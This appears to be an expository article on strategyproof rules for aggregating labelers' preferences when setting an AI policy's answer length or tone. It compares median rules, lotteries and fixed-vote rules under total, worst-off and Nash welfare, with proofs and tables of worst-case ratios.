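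The lottery's probabilities ensure that a labeler cannot gain by exaggerating. Suppose the labeler at 1 reports 1 + t, where t is less than 1. The midpoint moves towards her by t/2, and the lottery chooses it half the time, so she gains t/4. But the upper end moves away from her by t, and the lottery chooses it a quarter of the time, so she loses t/4. If t is larger than 1, the midpoint moves past her and she loses overall. If she reports less than 1, both the upper end and the midpoint move away from her. A labeler between the two ends can change the outcome only by pushing an end outwards, and she loses at least as much from that as she could gain from the midpoint.

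No strategyproof lottery can guarantee an expected largest distance below 3/2 times the optimum. Suppose two labelers have ideals of 0 and 1. The distances from any outcome to 0 and to 1 add up to at least 1, so one of the labelers has an expected distance of at least 1/2. Suppose it is the labeler at 1. If she reports 2 instead, the expected distance between the outcome and 1 must still be at least 1/2, or she would gain by lying. The lottery depends only on the reports, so the same bound holds when the true ideals are 0 and 2. In that case the best outcome is 1, with a largest distance of 1, and any outcome y has a largest distance of 1 + |y − 1|. The expected largest distance is therefore at least 3/2.

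This lottery's strategyproofness depends on losses that grow in proportion to distance. Suppose the labeler at 1 instead loses the square of the distance, because she minds big errors much more than small ones. Her expected loss is 0.375 if she reports honestly and 0.333 if she reports 4/3, so she gains by exaggerating. The median rule is strategyproof for any single-peaked preferences, including these.

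### When the policy can vary its answers

The 3/2 figure comes from finding the worst-off labeler in each draw and then averaging their losses. Max-min welfare for a shared policy instead takes the lowest of the labelers' expected rewards, and by that standard the left-right-middle lottery is optimal.

With extreme ideals of 0 and 1, a labeler whose ideal is x has an expected distance of

x/4 + (1 − x)/4 + |x − 1/2| / 2 = 1/4 + |x − 1/2| / 2,

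which is never more than 1/2. No policy can do better for the worst-off, because the expected distances of the labelers at 0 and 1 always add up to at least 1. If the policy can vary the length of its answers, and labelers care only about their average distance over many answers, the price for the worst-off is 1.

Suppose 99 labelers want 0 and one wants 1. The table also includes the midpoint, which isn't strategyproof.

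| Rule | Expected total distance | Expected largest distance | Worst-off labeler's expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left-right-middle lottery | 50 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lottery matches the midpoint in the last column, but a model that uses it gives very short answers a quarter of the time and very long ones another quarter. If people dislike big errors disproportionately, they would prefer the midpoint every time, and the lottery is no longer strategyproof. If the developer uses the lottery once to choose a fixed length, the draw can leave someone at a distance of 1 permanently, and the relevant price is then 3/2.

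Protecting one labeler in a hundred also raises the total distance from 1 to 50, with or without strategyproofness, but the price of strategyproofness doesn't include that increase.

### Between the average and the worst-off

The total and the largest distance are the two ends of a family of objectives, the p-norms:

(d_1^p + … + d_k^p)^(1/p),

where d_i is labeler i's distance and p is at least 1. At p = 1 this is the total distance, and as p grows it approaches the largest. Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, proved that the median's worst-case ratio is 2^(1 − 1/p) and that no deterministic strategyproof rule does better.

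The upper bound follows from the same pairing as in the proof for the total distance. Take a pair of labelers whose ideals are a distance g apart. The median lies between them, so the p-th powers of their distances to it add up to at most g^p. For any outcome, this sum is at least 2(g/2)^p = g^p / 2^(p − 1), its value at the pair's midpoint. The median's sum over all pairs is therefore at most 2^(p − 1) times the best sum, and taking the p-th root gives 2^(1 − 1/p). The earlier argument with reports of 0 and 1 also gives the lower bound here, because choosing either labeler's point gives exactly this ratio.

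The price rises smoothly from 1 to 2 as the objective gives more weight to the worst-off, while the median remains the best deterministic strategyproof rule throughout. If lotteries are allowed, the best rule depends on the objective. At p = 2, the objective is equivalent to minimising the sum of squared distances, and the best outcome is the average of the ideal points. *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (Feldman and Wilf, 2011) shows that for this sum the median guarantees a ratio of 2, the best for a deterministic strategyproof rule. It also gives a lottery that guarantees 1.5, the best for any strategyproof rule, by choosing the average of the reports half the time and a randomly drawn labeler's report otherwise.

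This lottery has a ratio of exactly 1.5 whenever the ideals aren't all the same. Choosing a random labeler's ideal gives, on average, twice the sum of squared distances that choosing the average gives, and the lottery does each half the time. It is strategyproof for a similar reason to the left-right-middle lottery. If a labeler moves her report t away from her ideal, the average moves by t/k. Since the lottery picks the average half the time, this reduces her expected distance from the outcome by at most t/(2k). But the lottery picks her own report with probability 1/(2k), which increases her expected distance by t/(2k).

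If we take the square root of the sum of squared distances to get the 2-norm, the median's ratio becomes √2, about 1.41, and the lottery's becomes (1 + √2)/2, about 1.21. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under L_p-norm Social Cost*, remark that one can convert Feldman and Wilf's ratios by taking square roots. This works for the median, but for the lottery it gives √1.5, about 1.22, which is slightly too high because the average of the square roots is lower than the square root of the average.

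Feigenbaum and colleagues found that lotteries seemed to stop helping for finite whole numbers p above 2. They considered every lottery that mixes, with fixed probabilities, particular labelers' reports, particular positions in the sorted list of reports, and the best outcome for the given p. None of the strategyproof ones has a better worst case than the median when the number of labelers is unlimited. But these lotteries leave out the average of the reports, which is the best outcome only at p = 2. Chan and colleagues show that Feldman and Wilf's lottery beats the median for every finite p above about 1.6. The table gives the guarantees for any number of labelers.

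| Objective | Median rule | Average or random labeler |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (total distance) | 1 | 2 |
| p = 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| p = 3 | 1.59 | 1.42 |
| p = 4 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Largest distance | 2 | 2 |

For the largest distance, the left-right-middle lottery is better than both, at 1.5.

### Several features

If labelers disagree about tone as well as length, each has an ideal point in a plane, or in a space with one dimension per feature, and loses the straight-line distance from it. The median rule extends naturally by taking the median of each feature separately, and it remains strategyproof. The price for the total distance rises above 1, while the price for the largest distance stays at 2 if the rule is deterministic. The figures below are for unlimited numbers of labelers.

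| Number of features | Total distance, deterministic | Largest distance, deterministic | Largest distance, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | at least 1.605 |
| Any number | 1.55 | 2 | 2 |

To see why the first column rises, consider labelers with ideals (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The median of each feature is 0, so the rule chooses (0, 0), with a total distance of 5. The third labeler's ideal has a total distance of only 2√5, about 4.47, so the ratio is about 1.12. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, proved that this is the worst case for three labelers. For any odd k, they found a worst-case ratio in the plane of

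√2 × √(k² + 1) / (k + 1),

which is about 1.20 for five labelers and approaches √2 as k grows. They also proved that no other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats all labelers alike has a lower worst case.

On a line, each labeler pulls the outcome with the smallest total distance to the ideal points either up or down, and she can reverse her pull only by reporting a point on the other side of that outcome. In a plane, this outcome is where equally strong pulls toward all the ideal points cancel out (unless it coincides with somebody's ideal point). Reporting a more distant point in the same direction still changes nothing, as Goel and Hann-Caruthers note. But a labeler can now change the direction of her pull slightly, for example by overstating how formal she wants answers to be relative to their length, which moves the outcome. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in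 Euclidean and Manhattan Space* (2020) proves that no deterministic strategyproof rule comes arbitrarily close to the smallest total distance, even if it favors some labelers.

For many years the best guarantee for medians with d features was √d, which grows with each added feature. Gravin and Jia (2025) proved in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d* that the median's total distance is at most √(6√3 − 8), about 1.547, times the optimum for any number of features, and they constructed examples that come arbitrarily close to this ratio. In a preprint from September 2026, Jia proves that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio for all numbers of labelers and features. Rules that favor some labelers can do better in small groups. With four labelers and three or more features, counting one labeler's report twice lowers the worst-case ratio from at least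 1.488 to 1.414, but this advantage disappears as the group grows.

A lottery can lower the utilitarian price in the plane. *Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2026) analyses a rule that rotates the axes by a random angle before taking the medians, which guarantees a price of at most 4/π, about 1.27, instead of 1.41. Suppose half the labelers want one point and half want another, a distance of 1 away. If an axis runs along the line between the points, the medians fall on that line and the outcome is optimal. At an angle θ to that line, the medians can land on the corner of a right-angled triangle, at distances of cos θ and sin θ from the two groups. The sum of these distances is 1.41 at 45 degrees, but it averages 4/π over all angles. Labelers can't exploit the rotation because the angle doesn't depend on their reports.

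When the objective is the largest distance, choosing any labeler's point achieves a ratio of 2 with any number of features, because the proof doesn't depend on the points lying on a line. *Strategic Facility Location with p-Norm Social Costs* (Hastings, 2026) proves that choosing the median of each feature gives a ratio of at most 3 with any number of features, and at most 2 with two features. This holds for any norm that doesn't depend on which labeler has which distance and never falls when a labeler's distance grows. Examples are the largest distance and the combined distance of the worst-off tenth of labelers.

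### Spoiling a feature to keep labelers honest

A second feature can help the worst-off when only two labelers disagree. In *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces*, Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon (2026) treat the two ideals as opposite corners of a square and choose one of the other two corners at random. If the ideals are 1 apart, each labeler ends up 0.71 from the chosen point, while the best possible distance is 0.5. The ratio of these distances is √2, which is lower than the best achievable ratio on a line, 3/2.

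The trick even works without a lottery if labelers can report only on length and agree about tone. The rule chooses the midpoint between the extreme reported lengths, then moves the tone away from the shared ideal by half the distance between those lengths. If the extreme ideals are 0 and 1, the labeler at 1 is √(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.71 away from the outcome. If she reports 1 + t, the midpoint moves towards her, but the tone gets worse, and her distance becomes √((1 + t²)/2), which is never smaller. The developer deliberately makes answers worse for everyone, in proportion to how much labelers claim to disagree. The largest distance is lower than under the left-right-middle lottery, but a labeler at the midpoint, who would get her ideal answer under the median rule, might not see this as protection.

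With more labelers and features, even lotteries do little to improve the guarantee. Nguyễn and colleagues show that in the plane no strategyproof lottery can guarantee less than about 1.605 when there are many labelers. Hastings and Ivkov (2026), in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, prove that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee any fixed number below 2 for all numbers of labelers and features. Choosing the average half the time and a random labeler's point otherwise guarantees 2 − 1/k, so it is nearly optimal in the worst case. These bounds again apply when the worst-off labeler is identified separately in each draw.

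All the results for several features assume that labelers care equally about each feature, so two people with the same ideal point rank all outcomes alike. As Jia points out, real preferences can differ, with one person caring mostly about length and another mostly about tone. Taking the median of each feature is still strategyproof for such labelers, as long as each judges length and tone independently. The randomly rotated rule is no longer strategyproof, because its axes mix length with tone. A labeler who cares mostly about length could misreport her position on one axis to correct an error in length that comes from the other.

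## When rewards are counted instead of distances, where does Nash welfare fall?

On a line, the median rule minimises the total distance, and no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee for the largest distance. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the labelers' rewards, so we have to choose what counts as zero reward. We can't use distances in place of rewards, because multiplying them would give the best possible score, zero, to any outcome that exactly matched one labeler's ideal, however far it was from everyone else's.

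Limiting the line to an interval gives rewards a zero point. Suppose a developer allows answers of 100 to 500 words and maps them to a scale from 0 to 1, so that 300 words is at 1/2. A labeler's reward is 1 minus the distance between the outcome and her ideal point. She gets 1 for her ideal length and 0 only if her ideal is at one end of the scale and the outcome is at the other. Lam, Aziz and Walsh (2023) use this reward, which they trace to Moulin, to compare all three objectives in *Nash Welfare and Facility Location*.

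Counting rewards instead of distances also changes which cases matter. If two labelers want 0.50 and 0.52, the best largest distance is 0.01, and choosing either labeler's ideal doubles it, although neither would mind much. Walsh, in *Approximate Mechanism Design for Facility Location with Multiple Objectives*, argues that distance ratios concentrate on such easy cases and neglect those where somebody has to be far from the outcome. With rewards, the best minimum is at least 1/2, because the outcome 1/2 guarantees everyone that much, so a rule has a large ratio for the minimum only if it leaves someone with very little.

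The median rule can leave some labelers with no reward. If two labelers want 0 and one wants 1, it chooses 0, and the third labeler gets nothing. Choosing 1/2 would have given everybody 1/2, so the ratio is infinite for both the minimum and the geometric mean. The ratio for the largest distance in the same example is only 2. If 51 labelers want 0 and 49 want 1, the median rule gives 49 people a reward of 0. It still maximises the average reward, so the utilitarian price is 1.

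### A default in the middle

The midpoint-or-nearest rule, which has all its fixed votes at 1/2, avoids this problem. Moulin's theorem implies that it is strategyproof, and we can also show this directly. Suppose there are reports on both sides of 1/2, so the rule chooses 1/2. A labeler whose ideal point is 0.9 wants a higher outcome, but the rule goes above 1/2 only if every report does, and someone else has reported a point below it. Reporting a point below 1/2 herself could lower the outcome but not raise it. Now suppose every ideal point is above 1/2, so the rule chooses the lowest. The labeler with the lowest ideal point gets what she wants, and the others can change the outcome only by reporting something lower, which moves it away from their own ideal points.

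The rule guarantees every labeler a reward of at least 1/2, because the outcome is either 1/2, which is at most 1/2 away from any point, or in the same half of the interval as all the ideal points.

With two labelers, the worst-case ratio for max-min welfare is 3/2. It occurs when they want 0 and 1/2. The rule chooses 1/2, which gives the labeler at 0 a reward of 1/2, while choosing 1/4 would have given both labelers 3/4. If they want 0 and 1, the rule also chooses 1/2, which is optimal for max-min welfare.

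The best possible minimum reward is never more than 3/2 times the outcome's minimum reward. Let d be the largest distance between the outcome and any labeler's ideal, so the outcome's minimum reward is 1 − d. The outcome always lies between the lowest and highest ideals, so those two are at least d apart, and no outcome can give both of them more than 1 − d/2. The ratio is therefore at most (1 − d/2)/(1 − d), which grows with d and equals 3/2 when d is 1/2, its largest possible value.

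Walsh also proves that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a smaller ratio. Lam and colleagues give the same argument:

1. Suppose a rule does better than 3/2, and two labelers report 0 and 1. The rule chooses some point, say 1/2 + ε, where ε is 0 or more. (If the point is below 1/2, the mirror image of the argument applies.)
2. Now suppose the true ideals are 0 and 1/2 + ε. The best minimum reward is 3/4 − ε/2. To do better than 3/2, the rule has to give the labeler at 0 more than two thirds of that, which is 1/2 − ε/3. The outcome must therefore be below 1/2 + ε/3.
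3. The second labeler then doesn't get her ideal. But if she reports 1, the reports are 0 and 1, the rule chooses 1/2 + ε, and she gets exactly what she wants. So the rule isn't strategyproof.

Adding labelers who want 1/2 doesn't change this argument, so the price for the worst-off is 3/2 if the developer has to choose one length. The midpoint-or-nearest rule also achieves 2, the best possible ratio for the largest distance, so a developer who cares about the worst-off can use it without deciding whether to count distances or rewards.

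### Why the Nash outcome rewards exaggeration

With two labelers, the outcome with the highest Nash welfare is the midpoint between their ideals. Lam and colleagues use this case to show that labelers can manipulate the Nash outcome. If the ideals are 0 and 1/2, the Nash outcome is 1/4, and both labelers get a reward of 3/4. If the second labeler reports 1 instead, the outcome moves to 1/2, which raises her reward to 1 and lowers the first labeler's to 1/2.

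With more labelers, the incentive is easier to picture as a tug-of-war. Maximising the product of rewards is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, and the slope of log x is 1/x, so each labeler pulls the outcome towards her ideal with a strength of 1 divided by her reward. The Nash outcome is where the pulls balance. A labeler who gets 1/2 pulls twice as hard as one who gets 1, whereas under the average everybody pulls equally hard.

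Suppose nine labelers want 0 and one wants 1/2. At outcome 0, the nine pull with a total strength of 9 and the tenth with a strength of 2, so the Nash outcome is 0 and the tenth labeler gets a reward of 1/2. If she claims to want 1, the Nash outcome moves to 1/10. There her apparent reward is 1/10, so she appears to pull with a strength of 10, which balances the total pull of the other nine, whose rewards are 9/10 each. Her true reward rises to 0.6.

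When every labeler wants either 0 or 1, the Nash outcome is the average of the ideals. If 30 percent of the labelers want 1 and the rest want 0, the outcome is 0.3. Lam and colleagues prove a more general guarantee called unanimous fair share: labelers with the same ideal each get a reward at least equal to their group's share of the population. The midpoint doesn't have this property, because it gives 99 labelers at 0 only 1/2 each if a single labeler wants 1. In other cases the Nash outcome can be hard to describe, and it doesn't have to lie between the median and the midpoint. If three labelers want 0, three want 1/2 and one wants 1, the median and the midpoint are both 1/2, but the Nash outcome is about 0.45.

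### A constant loss for each labeler

The midpoint-or-nearest rule gives everyone a reward of at least 1/2, so its Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the rewards, is also at least 1/2. The optimal Nash welfare is at most 1, so the ratio of the optimum to the rule's Nash welfare is at most 2.

With k ≥ 3 labelers, the worst case has k − 1 of them at 0 and one at 1/2. The rule chooses 1/2, which gives the last labeler a reward of 1 and the others 1/2 each, for a product of 1/2^(k−1). An outcome of 0 would give the last labeler 1/2 and the others 1 each, for a product of 1/2. The ratio of the products is 2^(k−2), so the ratio of the geometric means is its kth root, 2^((k−2)/k).

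| Number of labelers | Ratio of products | Ratio of geometric means |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 256 | 1.74 |
| 100 | about 3 × 10^29 | 1.97 |

The two columns describe the same outcomes, but one looks harmless and the other catastrophic, which is why two results on Nash welfare seem to disagree. Lam and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule keeps the product within a single constant factor of the best for every number of labelers. Walsh (2025) proves in *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* that the midpoint-or-nearest rule keeps the geometric mean within a factor of 2 of the best.

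Both are true, because a small loss for each labeler compounds in a product. If a rule lowers the geometric mean by 1 percent, the product for 1,000 labelers falls by a factor of more than 20,000. To keep the product within a constant factor, the rule's loss per labeler would have to shrink towards zero as the number of labelers grows. A version of the proof by Lam and colleagues shows why a rule can't achieve this.

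Suppose m labelers want 0 and another m want 1. The best outcome for Nash welfare is 1/2, and any outcome at least 1/8 away from it lowers the product of rewards by a factor of at least (16/15)^m. When m is large, a rule that stays within a constant factor of the best product therefore has to choose a point between 3/8 and 5/8. Now suppose the second group really wants 1/2. The best outcome is then 1/4, and by the same reasoning the rule has to choose a point below 3/8, which is more than 1/8 away from what the second group wants. If they all report 1 instead, the outcome will be less than 1/8 away. A strategyproof rule can't allow this, because the members of the group could switch to the lie one at a time, and no single switch may bring the outcome closer to their shared ideal.

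This argument concerns how fast the loss per labeler can shrink, so it doesn't tell a developer much about the size of the loss. For that, Walsh gives a lower bound on the geometric mean of 3/(2√2), or about 1.06, for the deterministic strategyproof rules that Moulin's theorem covers. With two labelers, such a rule takes the median of their reports and one fixed vote. Let the fixed vote be at a, where a is 1/2 or less, and let the labelers want a and 1. The rule chooses a, which gives them rewards of 1 and a, and a geometric mean of √a. The midpoint would have given both of them (1 + a)/2. The ratio is

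(1 + a) / (2√a),

which is smallest when a is as large as possible. At a = 1/2, it is 3/(2√2). If the fixed vote is above 1/2, labelers who want 0 and a lead to the same bound.

For two labelers, the price is exactly 3/(2√2), because the midpoint-or-nearest rule, which has its single fixed vote at 1/2, has a worst-case ratio equal to the lower bound. The same lower bound applies to any two groups of equal size. For more than two labelers, Walsh leaves open where the price lies between 1.06 and 2.

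### Spreading the fixed votes

A different rule narrows that gap considerably. In *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location*, Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021) study the rule that puts the k − 1 fixed votes at 1/k, 2/k and so on up to (k − 1)/k. With ten labelers, the fixed votes are at 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. If three labelers want 1 and seven want 0, the median of all 19 votes is 0.3, which is also the Nash outcome. The rule matches the Nash outcome whenever every labeler wants either 0 or 1.

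This rule therefore loses nothing in the kind of example that ruins the median rule, but it loses some welfare when ideals lie in between. Suppose 73 of 100 labelers want 0 and 27 want 0.27. The rule chooses 0.27, where the geometric mean is 0.79. The Nash outcome is 0, where the geometric mean is 0.92, so the ratio is 1.16.

A short calculation shows that this is about as bad as it gets. Suppose the rule chooses y, and the Nash outcome z is lower. Because the fixed votes are evenly spaced, at least a share y of the labelers have ideals at or above y. Moving the outcome from y to z cuts the reward of each of these labelers to at most 1 − (y − z) times what it was. It raises the reward of anyone else by a factor of at most (1 − z)/(1 − y), which is the factor for a labeler who wants 0. The ratio of the geometric means is therefore at most

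((1 − z)/(1 − y))^(1 − y) × (1 − y + z)^y.

The largest value of this expression is about 1.16, at y = 0.27 and z = 0. By symmetry, the same bound holds if z is higher than y. So for a developer who has to choose one outcome, the price for Nash welfare is between 1.06 and 1.16, compared with 1 for the average and 1.5 for the minimum.

Aziz and colleagues prove that the evenly spaced rule is the only strategyproof rule that guarantees every group with a shared ideal a reward equal to its share of the labelers. They also consider a developer who ignores the incentive problem and averages the reports. Once every labeler's report is her best response to the others', the average equals the outcome that the evenly spaced rule would have chosen from honest reports. In the example above, honest reports average 0.07. The 27 labelers who want 0.27 can all report 1, which moves the average to 0.27.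 The others can't pull it back because they already report 0.

The theorem behind this result requires a rule whose outcome rises whenever any labeler's report does, so it doesn't cover a developer who applies the Nash formula to the reports. For example, the Nash outcome is 0.5 whether three labelers report 0, 0.5 and 0.9 or 0, 0.5 and 1.

### What hedging costs

The fixed votes protect against a lopsided outcome, but they do so by lowering the rewards of labelers who agree with each other. Suppose 99 labelers want 0 and one wants 1/2. The midpoint-or-nearest rule chooses 1/2, which gives an average reward of 0.505, while choosing 0 would have given 0.995. Compared with choosing 0, the rule halves the rewards of 99 labelers to raise the other's from 1/2 to 1. It doesn't even help the worst-off here, because the lowest reward is 1/2 either way.

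The waste comes from the need for honest reports. If the hundredth labeler wanted 1, the outcome 0 would give her no reward, so a rule with a good guarantee for the minimum reward would have to move the outcome far towards 1. A labeler who wants 1/2 can pretend to want 1, so the rule has to give her an outcome near 1/2 when she reports honestly.

The loss in the average is slightly larger when the hundredth labeler actually wants 1. The rule then gives everyone 1/2, for a total of 50, when the outcome 0 would have given a total of 99. For k labelers, the ratio is 2 − 2/k, which Lam and colleagues prove is the worst case.

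A developer can choose a weaker guarantee. The weakest that Aziz and colleagues consider gives every labeler at least 1/k. They show that a strategyproof rule that treats labelers alike, and chooses any point that everybody agrees on, gives this guarantee exactly when all its fixed votes are between 1/k and 1 − 1/k. Of these rules, the constrained median has the best worst-case average. It puts half of the fixed votes at 1/k and half at 1 − 1/k, give or take one. It therefore chooses the median unless the median is closer than 1/k to an end of the scale. In that case it chooses the point 1/k from that end, or the report nearest to that point if every report is closer to the end.

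Its worst case for the average again has k − 1 labelers at 0 and one at 1. The outcome is 1/k, and the ratio is

1 + (k − 2)/(k² − 2k + 2).

This is 1.2 for three labelers, 1.10 for ten and 1.01 for a hundred. No rule that guarantees everyone 1/k can do better, even one that isn't strategyproof. The loss in average reward therefore comes entirely from the guarantee, not from strategyproofness.

A guarantee of 1/k isn't worth much when k is large, though. The table shows the worst-case ratios for 100 labelers.

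| Rule | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Constrained median | 1.01 | 5.05 | 50.5 |
| Evenly spaced fixed votes | 1.21 | 1.16 | 50.5 |
| Midpoint-or-nearest | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.5 |

The two figures of 50.5 come from one example, where 99 labelers want 0.01 and one wants 1. Both rules choose 0.01, which gives the labeler who wants 1 only 0.01, although the midpoint would have given everyone at least 0.505. The constrained median gives a low geometric mean when the labelers split evenly. If 50 want 0.01 and 50 want 1, it chooses 0.01, and half of them get only 0.01.

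The differences are smaller in less extreme cases. Aziz and colleagues give an example where four of six labelers want 0, one wants 0.8 and one wants 1. The median rule chooses 0, the constrained median 1/6, the evenly spaced rule 1/3 and the midpoint-or-nearest rule 1/2. The Nash outcome is 0.28.

A developer who hasn't settled on an objective might reasonably prefer the evenly spaced rule, which stays within about 21 percent of the best average and 16 percent of the best geometric mean. It protects sizeable minorities well but does little for a lone dissenter. Only the midpoint-or-nearest rule in this table would help her.

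### When the policy can vary its answers

The figures so far apply to a developer who picks one length. A shared policy can also vary its answers, and if labelers care only about their expected rewards, the order of the three objectives changes.

A lottery over lengths can't achieve higher welfare than the best single length under any of the three objectives, because replacing the lottery with its average length doesn't increase any labeler's expected distance. But lotteries do give the developer more strategyproof rules to choose from.

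The median rule remains optimal for the average. The left-right-middle lottery minimizes the worst-off labeler's expected distance and therefore maximizes her expected reward, so the price for max-min welfare falls from 3/2 to 1.

Nash welfare does worse, because even with lotteries no strategyproof rule always achieves its optimum. Suppose two labelers want 0 and one wants 1/2. The only policy that maximizes Nash welfare always gives 0, which gives the third labeler a reward of 1/2. If she reports 3/4, the policies that maximize Nash welfare are all the lotteries between 0 and 3/4 with an average of 1/6. The worst of these for her gives 3/4 with probability 2/9 and 0 otherwise, and her true expected reward is 7/9 × 1/2 + 2/9 × 3/4, or about 0.56. She therefore gains by misreporting, whichever of these lotteries the rule uses.

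If the policy can vary, the price of strategyproofness is exactly 1 for the other two objectives but still above 1 for Nash welfare. The price for Nash welfare is at most 1.16, since the evenly spaced rule is still available. Nash welfare therefore moves from the middle price to the highest, although the loss is small. The left-right-middle lottery is a poor choice for Nash welfare. If one labeler wants 1 and the rest want 0, the lottery gives everybody an expected reward of 1/2, and the ratio for the geometric mean approaches 2 as the number of labelers grows.

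Lotteries look much worse if the developer draws one length and keeps it. Walsh and Walsh (2025) measure welfare this way, computing the minimum or the geometric mean in each draw and then averaging. The left-right-middle lottery then has a ratio of 2 for the minimum, which is worse than the midpoint-or-nearest rule, which uses no lottery. For the geometric mean, the lottery's ratio approaches 4.

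The lottery chooses an end half of the time, so somebody at the other end may get nothing. Walsh fixes this by moving any extreme report below 1/3 up to 1/3, and any above 2/3 down to 2/3, before drawing. If all the reports are below 1/3 or all are above 2/3, the rule chooses the one nearest to the middle. This lowers the ratio for the minimum reward to 4/3, and no strategyproof lottery does better. But it raises the ratio for the largest distance from 3/2 to 2, so with lotteries, unlike with deterministic rules, the developer has to decide whether to count distances or rewards.

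### Who decides where the scale ends?

All of these figures depend on the interval, which the developer chooses. Suppose two labelers want 100 words and one wants 500, and the limits are 100 and 500. The Nash outcome is a third of the way up the scale, at about 233 words, and the midpoint-or-nearest rule chooses 300. If the developer raises the upper limit to 900 words, though no labeler wants more than 500, the third labeler's ideal moves from 1 to 1/2 on the 0-to-1 scale.

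| Upper limit | Median rule | Nash outcome | Midpoint-or-nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 100 | 233 | 300 |
| 900 words | 100 | 100 | 500 |

The Nash outcome falls because the wider scale makes everyone look better off. A labeler who wants 500 words and gets 100 now has a reward of 1/2 instead of 0, so she has less influence on the outcome. The midpoint-or-nearest rule's outcome rises because its default is the middle of the scale, and it now gives the third labeler the length she wants. A developer who uses either rule has to justify the scale's limits as well as the rule.

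Even with a fixed interval, the ratio depends on which outcome counts as zero reward. When reward is 1 minus distance, a labeler who wants 1/2 can never get less than 1/2, while a labeler who wants 0 may get 0. If we instead divide each labeler's distance by the largest distance she could face, everybody's worst outcome gives a reward of 0. Walsh shows that the midpoint-or-nearest rule then has a ratio of 4/3 for the minimum instead of 3/2, which matches the lower bound for deterministic strategyproof rules. The worst case still has ideals of 0 and 1/2, but the best outcome is now 1/3 instead of 1/4, because the labeler in the middle loses twice as much reward for the same distance.

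The good results for Nash welfare also depend on labelers wanting the outcome to be close to a point. Labelers may instead want to avoid a point, as when answers vary along a political scale and each labeler wants them as far as possible from a position she detests. *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems* (2025) studies this case, with a labeler's reward equal to the distance between the outcome and the point she detests. A deterministic strategyproof rule can then have at most two possible outcomes. If one labeler detests the first and another detests the second, one of them gets 0 whichever the rule chooses, even though a third outcome would give both of them something. The price of strategyproofness for Nash welfare is therefore unlimited for deterministic rules. A policy that ignores the labelers and draws answers evenly from the whole scale achieves a ratio of about 2.41, and no strategyproof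 lottery can guarantee less than about 1.10.

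## When labelers differ in how strongly they care, can max-min be the cheapest target?

Labelers with ideal points on a line disagree about which outcome is best. Theoretical papers mostly assume instead that a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of features. She then always prefers more of a given feature or always prefers less, and never wants a moderate amount. But two labelers who want the same thing can still care about it to very different degrees.

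Take a single feature, say how formal the answers are. The policy sets the average formality z anywhere from −1 (casual) to 1 (formal), and labeler i gets

(1 + t_i × z) / 2,

where t_i is a private weight between −1 and 1. A labeler with weight 1 gets 0 from casual answers and 1 from formal ones. A labeler with weight −0.1 gets 0.55 from casual answers and 0.45 from formal ones. Everybody gets 1/2 at z = 0, and it makes no difference whether the policy gets there with moderately formal answers or with an even mix of the two extremes.

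In this setting the price of strategyproofness is 1 for max-min welfare, √2 for Nash welfare and 3/2 for utilitarian welfare. This order is the reverse of the one for a developer who has to pick one length for labelers with ideal points.

### Only the direction counts

Fix a strategyproof rule and everyone's report except labeler 1's. Whether her weight is 0.1 or 0.9, she wants z to be as high as possible. If one of these reports led to a higher z than the other, she would make that report regardless of her true weight. The rule must therefore choose the same z for every positive report and, by the same argument, the same z for every negative report. The z for positive reports can't be lower than the z for negative reports, or she would lie about the direction.

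So a strategyproof rule can use only the signs of the weights. Conversely, any rule that looks only at signs, and never lowers z when a labeler switches from negative to positive, is strategyproof. Lotteries don't help, because a labeler cares only about the average z. (A labeler with weight 0 is indifferent, so a rule could react to her report without tempting her to lie, but this doesn't change any of the prices.)

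*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also points out that a utilitarian can't learn how much people care from comparisons alone. Here the problem remains even if every labeler can write down her weight.

### The three prices

For max-min welfare, the developer can use a unanimity rule that chooses 1 if all the weights are positive, −1 if all are negative, and 0 otherwise. When all the signs agree, the matching extreme is best for everyone. When they don't, any z other than 0 leaves somebody below 1/2, so z = 0 is the max-min policy. The rule always chooses the optimum, so the price is 1.

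For utilitarian welfare, suppose half the labelers have positive weights and half have negative ones. The rule chooses some z based only on these signs. If z is 0 or less, the positive half may have weights of 1 while the negative half are almost indifferent. The average weight is then almost 1/2, so always giving formal answers yields an average reward of almost 3/4. The rule yields at most 1/2, so the ratio is at least 3/2. If z is above 0, the same argument works with the two halves swapped.

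To find a rule that achieves 3/2, let p be the share of labelers with positive weights. For a given z, the ratio is largest when one side has weights of full size and the other side is almost indifferent. The two possibilities give

(1 + p) / (1 + p × z) and (2 − p) / (1 − (1 − p) × z).

These are equal at

z = (2p − 1) / (1 + 2p − 2p²),

and both then equal 1 + 2p(1 − p). This value of z rises with p, so the rule is strategyproof.

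| Labelers with positive weights | z | Worst-case ratio for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.50 |
| 60% | 0.14 | 1.48 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 1.32 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The price is exactly 3/2 for any even number of labelers. An odd number can't split evenly, so the price is slightly lower (1.44 for three labelers).

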